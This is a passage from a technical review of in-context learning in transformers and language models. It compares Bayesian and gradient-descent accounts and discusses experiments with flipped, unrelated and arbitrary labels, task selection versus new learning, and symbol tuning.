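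This shows that Bayesian prediction can plateau permanently when the right hypothesis is missing. Feder and Urbanke suggest that language models likewise keep incurring extra prediction error on unfamiliar text, however long the prompt. But it is unclear whether flipped sentiment labels are unfamiliar in this sense. With a long enough prompt, LLaMa-2 70B labelled film reviews almost as accurately with flipped labels as with the usual ones, which would be surprising if it had no hypothesis close to the flipped mapping.

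The researchers also changed the rules partway through a sequence. The transformers had been trained only on sequences with constant rules, and they adapted about as slowly as a Bayesian predictor that assumes the rules never change. Replacing one of the two processes should have added 0.173 bits after 1,024 symbols, and replacing both should have added 0.345. Replacing both actually added 0.350 bits. These transformers did not favor recent evidence more than their training justified. Ordinary documents do change subject and speaker, so a language model could have learned to allow for such changes, which might explain the recency effect in Kossen and colleagues' experiment. No experiment has yet traced the effect to the training text.

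These studies also compare models of different sizes. When the connection between symbols and pairs changed with every sequence, the model had to infer it from the sequence itself. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer transformers had an extra loss of 0.134–0.143 bits, slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignores the hidden structure (0.124). Eight-layer models trained on four times as many sequences reached 0.040, close to the ideal 0.038, though the difference in training means the comparison does not isolate size. If label flips are also a kind of hidden structure, small language models may respond poorly to them because they approximate Bayesian updating badly, even if their prior is the same as a large model's.

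The content of the training data also affects in-context learning. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, examined priors that give more or less probability to unusual tasks. A heavy-tailed prior, in which extreme tasks are rare but not negligible, made it easier to select the right task when test conditions differed from training, but it worsened generalisation when training data were limited.

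The prior's tails affect how many demonstrations an unusual task needs. For a task six units from the centre of the prior, the log probability density is 18 below that of the most typical task under a standard bell curve, but only about 5 below under a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. If each demonstration adds 0.64, as in the comparison between flipped and random labels, making up the difference takes 28 demonstrations under the bell curve and 8 under the t-distribution. Two language models could therefore need very different numbers of flipped demonstrations because one was trained on more text with odd or reversed labels. This is a conjecture about language models, since Azizian and Hasan's experiments used numerical tasks such as random processes that drift back to an average.

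All these studies compare predictions, and a close match does not show how a network produces them. Feder and Urbanke state that agreement in loss does not establish that a transformer computes a Bayesian posterior. They suggest that the transformer may only need to use attention to collect the relevant counts and learn a rule that turns them into a forecast.

### Which versions the evidence excludes

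The evidence is strongest against the version of Bayesian updating in which a language model treats demonstrations as independent draws and gives them equal weight. Kossen and colleagues' results contradict it on real labelling tasks where the mapping changes, and Falck and colleagues' results contradict it on artificial data. Both studies used models from 2023 or earlier, but a general account of in-context learning has to cover those models too.

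The results also show that the prior on mappings like the flipped one cannot be exactly zero, at least on tasks where a model gives flipped labels to new inputs more often than chance. A Bayesian who claims that demonstrations can never overcome pretraining must therefore explain why the flipped examples change the model's answers but never make it as confident as it is with the usual labels. An incomplete set of hypotheses or a limit on how much evidence the model retains would explain this, but so would prompts that were too short.

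A Bayesian account with dependent demonstrations and an unknown prior remains possible, but it is weak because it can fit almost any result from a large language model, including recency, slow learning, plateaus and nonsense labels. The small transformers give it real support because the researchers fixed the prior before they looked at the behaviour. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be to estimate the prior and the discount from some prompts and use them to predict others, as Bigelow and colleagues did with steering. Fitting correct and flipped labels together would show whether one prior, with its sign reversed, can explain both curves.

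## Do the results show new learning or the selection of a known task?

A model can follow flipped labels by sorting reviews into positive and negative as it learned to in pretraining, then swapping the two label names, so success with flipped labels does not necessarily require new learning. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* nevertheless presents this success as learning "unseen associations".

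A model needs little information to learn flipped labels if it already treats the task as sentiment classification. Suppose reviews are favourable or unfavourable, long or short, and about comedies or dramas. That makes eight kinds of review and $2^8 = 256$ ways to assign two labels to them. Only two of these, the usual mapping and the flipped one, give every favourable review one label and every unfavourable review the other. A learner restricted to those two can choose between them after a single reliable demonstration. A learner that starts with all 256 equally likely has to see every kind of review, because the label of the eighth kind can't be inferred from the other seven.

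Unrelated labels have the same weakness, since "foo" and "bar" can also serve as new names for praise and blame. A stronger test would group the reviews differently. For example, the label could be "foo" for reviews that are favourable and long or unfavourable and short, and "bar" for the rest. If the four combinations are equally common, a classifier that uses only sentiment or only length gets 50% on this task, whichever names it uses. A model that did well would have combined two features it already knew into a rule that neither provides alone. Sorting the reviews by length alone would be a weaker test, because the model might switch to another classifier it already had.

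If a model only swaps the labels, it should also make errors on the same reviews as before. For example, a model that misclassifies sarcastic reviews under the usual labels should misclassify them under flipped ones. An experimenter could check this by comparing the errors review by review, since average accuracy doesn't show which reviews the model got wrong.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

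According to one account of in-context learning, a transformer's own weights stay fixed, but its computation on the prompt has the same effect as training a small model on the demonstrations by gradient descent. Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network, and it repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the errors.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked this out for a linear model that predicts $Wx$ from an input $x$. If the model starts with weights $W_0$, one step on the average squared error of $N$ demonstrations changes its prediction for a new input to

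$$(W_0 + \Delta W)x = W_0x + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - W_0x_i)(x_i^\top x)$$

The term $W_0x$ is the old prediction. Each demonstration adds a correction, which is its error under the old weights multiplied by its similarity to the new input and scaled by the step size $\eta$. Attention also combines information from other positions according to similarity. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a single simplified attention layer can carry out this step exactly. When they trained such a layer on random linear functions, its predictions matched those of gradient descent almost perfectly.

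Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, proved that a more standard transformer can also compute a gradient step, or update an exact regression solution one example at a time. They trained a 16-layer transformer on linear functions of eight variables. It behaved most like ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, and less like a single gradient step or nearest-neighbour prediction.

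To apply the idea to flipped labels, let $x$ be +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, and let a positive output mean the label "positive". Pretraining has set the single weight to +1, but a weight of −1 fits the flipped demonstrations. With $\eta = 0.25$, the weight after $k$ steps is $-1 + 2(0.75)^k$.

| Gradient steps | Output for a favourable review |
|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 |
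| 1 | +0.50 |
| 2 | +0.13 |
| 3 | −0.16 |
| 4 | −0.37 |
| 8 | −0.80 |
| 16 | −0.98 |

Correct labels would leave the output at +1, so after four steps the model gives the flipped answer, but much more weakly than it would give the usual one. A few steps of learning produce the same partial override as a lasting prior.

Bayesian updating can give exactly the same number as four gradient steps. Suppose a Bayesian learner starts with a bell-curve prior centred on +1 that carries as much weight as $r$ demonstrations. After $N$ flipped demonstrations, its average estimate is $(r - N)/(r + N)$. With $r = 7.4$ and $N = 16$, this is −0.37. We therefore can't distinguish the two accounts from a partial override at one prompt length.

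Longer prompts might distinguish the Bayesian learner from a model that takes a few steps on the average error. With 64 flipped demonstrations, the same Bayesian learner reaches −0.79, while four steps on the average error still give −0.37, because averaging removes the effect of the number of demonstrations. If each layer performed about one step, a model's depth would limit how far it could move from its pretrained weights, and confidence would level off in long prompts. This prediction assumes that the model averages the corrections instead of adding them and that the step size stays the same.

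Both accounts could also be true of a single model, because gradient descent describes how a model might compute an answer, while Bayesian updating describes which answer is best given a prior. Akyürek and colleagues found that their transformers approached Bayesian predictions as they became wider and deeper.

Neither study tested a pretrained preference that the demonstrations contradicted. Von Oswald and colleagues ran experiments that satisfied the assumption that the starting weights are close to zero, and they expected their results to explain only a limited part of what real transformers do. Knowing that a model uses gradient descent also doesn't settle whether a flip is new learning. In the worked example, the model keeps its division of reviews into +1 and −1 and learns to swap the labels by changing only the weight that connects this division to a label.

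### When the rule comes from an unfamiliar family

What a model can learn from a prompt depends on which functions it can fit. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this by training transformers with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch, each on one family of functions (linear functions, quadratic functions or small neural networks). Each function turned 20 input numbers into one output. They then gave each transformer examples from all three families and compared its errors with those of a conventional model from the transformer's training family, fitted to the same examples by gradient descent.

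A model reached almost zero error on new functions from the family it was trained on. When tested on another family, its errors approached those of the conventional model for the one it was trained on. For example, a transformer trained on linear functions treated quadratic data as though it were linear. Its error also rose sharply at exactly 20 examples, as linear regression's is known to do when there are as many examples as coefficients. Training on up to a million different linear functions did not improve performance on the other families.

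Wang and colleagues conclude that a model selects a function from the families it saw in pretraining and fits it to the prompt. Their results on four unfamiliar kinds of function, such as cubic ones, support this. Models trained on all three families had errors close to those of whichever model trained on only one family did best.

The quadratic test was a hard one, however. The quadratic functions were weighted sums of squared inputs, and the researchers drew the inputs from a bell curve centred on zero. The squares of such inputs are uncorrelated with the inputs themselves, so the best linear function without a constant term always predicts zero. A transformer limited to such linear functions could not usefully approximate the quadratic ones. The experiment shows that the models did not move beyond the linear functions they were trained on, but it tested them on functions that had almost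 nothing in common with those.

The study also used an artificial version of classification with meaningless labels. The model had to calculate a weighted sum of the inputs, round it down to a whole number, add a hidden shift, and use the result to pick a label from a long list. The weights and the shift stayed the same within a prompt. The weighted sum stands for the sentiment judgement, and the shift determines which arbitrary word goes with it.

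Models trained with a wider range of shifts did better on labels they had never seen, as long as the underlying function was linear, as in training. When Wang and colleagues used a quadratic function instead, training on more labels no longer helped, even though the right labels appeared in the prompt. They infer that a model first applies a familiar rule and then retrieves the label of an example in the same group as the new input. Success with "foo" and "bar" would then show only that the model can match new labels to groups it already recognises.

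This fits the swap argument, but the quadratic failure does little to confirm the proposed retrieval process. The earlier experiment had already shown that a transformer trained on linear functions cannot fit quadratic ones, so it would probably fail on the combined task however it handled the labels.

### How far does this apply to large language models?

Language models train on such varied text that nobody can list the families of tasks they know. But Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on a rule unlikely to have appeared in its training data. The model represents each word as a vector of 4,096 numbers, and they applied a random linear rule to 30 of those numbers to assign the word one of ten labels. Accuracy stayed near chance (10%) with up to 1,000 examples. The model did much better when the same ten word-label pairs repeated and it only had to look up an earlier answer.

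But even a good general learner might fail here. If it did not know which 30 numbers mattered, it would have to estimate 40,960 weights from at most 1,000 examples. To check that the task was learnable, the researchers successfully trained a GPT-2 model on it, but with vectors of only 20 numbers. Failure on an arbitrary property of word vectors is also weak evidence that a model could not learn an unfamiliar distinction between texts.

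Another of their experiments is closer to ordinary classification. Each sentence could be sorted by sentiment, subject or location, and all three criteria used the same meaningless strings as labels. As the number of examples grew, the model's answers fitted the criterion used in the demonstrations much better than the other two. The strings themselves gave no hint of the criterion, so the model must have used their pairing with the sentences. But sentiment, subject and location are all familiar criteria, so this is a clear case of learning from labels by selecting a known way to sort the sentences.

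Bornschein and colleagues report a test in which the inputs have no everyday meaning. The model reads a string of 20 zeros and ones and has to track its parity, answering "Even" or "Odd" for each digit. Gemini 1.5 Pro got about 20% of whole strings right after 100 examples, while Gemma-2 27B struggled to reach 2% after 300. Fine-tuning on about 100 examples brought Gemma to 100%.

These scores understate the models' accuracy per digit, because one wrong digit makes the whole string count as wrong. If errors were independent, 20% of strings correct would mean about 92% accuracy per digit, and 2% would mean 82%. Guessing would produce a correct string about once in a million attempts. The models therefore picked up much of the rule, but they could have recognised it instead of learning it, because parity is a standard concept in mathematics and computing.

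Wang and colleagues limit their claim in a way that makes it harder to test on language models. They accept that a model can learn new tasks from a familiar family, and suggest that the authorship task described earlier might belong to one because the training text could contain other authorship problems. But almost any task a model succeeds at could belong to a familiar family if the family is defined broadly enough. To test the claim fairly, a researcher would have to define the families before running the experiment.

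### Changing a known task or choosing another

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, describe both selection and learning with a single Bayesian model. They assume that pretraining tasks come in groups of similar linear functions. For an ideal learner, demonstrations then change how probable each group is ("re-weighting") and move the centre of each group towards the function in the prompt ("shifting"). The learner retrieves a known task when re-weighting dominates and learns a new one when shifting dominates.

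The difference matters for flipped labels because a model could reach the flipped answer either way. In a version of the earlier one-weight example, two learners both have a usual group centred on +1, but only one also has a flipped group centred on −1, with a prior probability of 1 in 10,000. The spread within each group is small enough that the group's centre counts for as much as 16 demonstrations.

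| Flipped demonstrations | Probability of the known flipped group | Prediction with that group | Prediction without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 4 | 0.06 | +0.51 | +0.60 |
| 8 | 0.81 | −0.75 | +0.33 |
| 16 | 0.999 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 64 | above 0.999 | −1.00 | −0.60 |

The learner that already has the flipped task switches to it within eight demonstrations, even though that task had a very low prior probability. The other learner has to adjust the usual mapping until it reverses, and the usual mapping still influences its predictions after 64 demonstrations. Slow, incomplete override is therefore consistent with a model having to alter a known mapping, but does not prove it, because a known flipped task would also take longer to select if its prior probability were lower or the evidence were noisier.

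Lin and Lee tested the sequence with GPT-4, using examples of a biased form of addition. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched ordinary addition and the percentage that matched the biased form, calculated from their error rates.

| Demonstrations | Ordinary addition | Biased addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% |
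| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% |

One or two examples that contradicted ordinary addition made GPT-4 more likely to add in the ordinary way, apparently because they helped it recognise the task. With more examples, it followed the biased rule in most cases, overriding a strong habit. Lin and Lee describe this later stage as learning, but the swap argument applies here too. If the bias is a fixed adjustment, the model can work out the ordinary sum and then adjust it.

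Their theory also predicts that random labels do more harm in long prompts, once the model starts fitting the labels instead of just recognising the task. They confirmed this by extending the random-label test beyond the 32 demonstrations where Min and colleagues stopped. They acknowledge that real language tasks are far more complex than their linear ones, and that the theory assumes demonstrations without label noise.

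### Models that memorise tasks and models that generalise

Whether a model selects or learns may depend on how it was trained. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares two Bayesian predictors with transformers trained from scratch on three kinds of artificial problem, using different numbers of training tasks. The memorising predictor allows for only the tasks that appeared in training, while the generalising predictor allows for every task that could have been drawn from the same distribution.

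One of their problems is to predict the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn. Suppose training included only two urns, one with 20% red balls and one with 80%, and a prompt then shows balls from a new urn with 60% red.

| Balls shown | Memorising prediction for red | Generalising prediction for red |
|---|---|---|
| 6 red out of 10 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 60 red out of 100 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The memorising predictor assigns increasing probability to the 80% urn and never converges on 60%, while the generalising predictor learns the new proportion. Both follow Bayes' rule exactly, so showing that a language model is Bayesian would not show whether it learns new tasks or selects old ones.

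With more training tasks, the transformers resembled the generalising predictor more closely. With an intermediate number of tasks, they generalised at first, then memorised as training continued. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy on the training tasks, which favours memorising, and simplicity, which favours generalising when there are many tasks. They model a transformer's behaviour as an average of the two predictors, with weights that depend on training, and report that this model predicts the transformer's outputs almost perfectly.

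Such an average could make the effect of pretraining permanent. If a model gave each predictor half the weight, its prediction after 100 balls would be 0.70, and more balls from the same urn would not lower it to 0.60. The plateau in confidence under flipped labels could have a similar cause if these weights stay fixed while the model reads the prompt.

Their classification problem comes closest to testing a conflict between labels learned in training and labels given in the prompt. During training, each item had a fixed label, and the prompt contained a labelled, slightly distorted copy of the item to be classified. A transformer could use either the label learned in training or the one in the prompt, and the two always matched. Showing it a familiar item with the opposite label in the prompt would reveal which it used.

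### Training on arbitrary labels

*Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence that training affects whether large language models override pretrained label mappings. The earlier flipped-label study of PaLM had found that instruction tuning made models less likely to follow flipped labels. In symbol tuning, researchers fine-tune a model on prompts with the usual labels replaced by arbitrary numbers, words or strings of letters. The prompts contain no instructions, so the model can find the answer only from the demonstrations.

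They tuned Flan-PaLM models on 22 datasets with about 30,000 symbols. The flipped-label test used two-class tasks from other datasets, with eight demonstrations per prompt. They counted the flipped answer as correct. The table shows the change in average accuracy after symbol tuning, in percentage points. The last two columns come from a larger set of 11 tasks, without instructions in the prompt.

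| Model | Flipped labels | Unrelated labels | Usual labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | +26.5 | +8.6 | −7.3 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | +33.7 | +9.8 | +0.8 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | +34.0 | +5.5 | +1.4 |

The tuning data contained no flipped labels, so the models did not simply memorise the reversal. Tuning had trained them to treat labels as symbols, and this carried over to flipped labels. However, the smallest model became less accurate with the usual labels, perhaps because tuning had weakened its pretrained mapping.

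The restoration was only partial. Before tuning, the models scored far below chance because they kept giving the usual answers. After tuning, their average score was not significantly better than guessing, although they clearly overrode their priors on some datasets. The tuned models did use their demonstrations, since they beat guessing when the labels were unrelated to the task. The labels' old meanings and the demonstrations therefore probably came close to cancelling out on average.

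The tuning mixture mattered more for overriding pretrained label meanings than for learning new label names. When Wei and colleagues combined symbol tuning with ordinary instruction data, 16% symbol data was enough to change performance with unrelated labels substantially, and larger shares added little. Performance with flipped labels kept improving as the share grew, in models of every size tested. A prompt that fails to override a prior in one model can therefore succeed in another with the same architecture and size, so the failure does not show a fixed limit of in-context learning.

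Symbol tuning still mostly teaches models new names for familiar groups, much as a wider range of labels did in Wang and colleagues' artificial task. It also improved performance on problems such as removing the last element of a list, by 18.2 points in the smallest model and 3.6 in the largest. This suggests a broader benefit, though such operations are not new to a model trained on code and text.

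*Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning* (2025) later applied the method to speech, using class names such as "alpha" and "beta" to keep the model from relying on what the original names mean. Bornschein and colleagues tuned a model on prompts from a single task with flipped labels, and it learned that one reversal. Symbol tuning, by contrast, made models more likely to follow reversals they had not been trained on.
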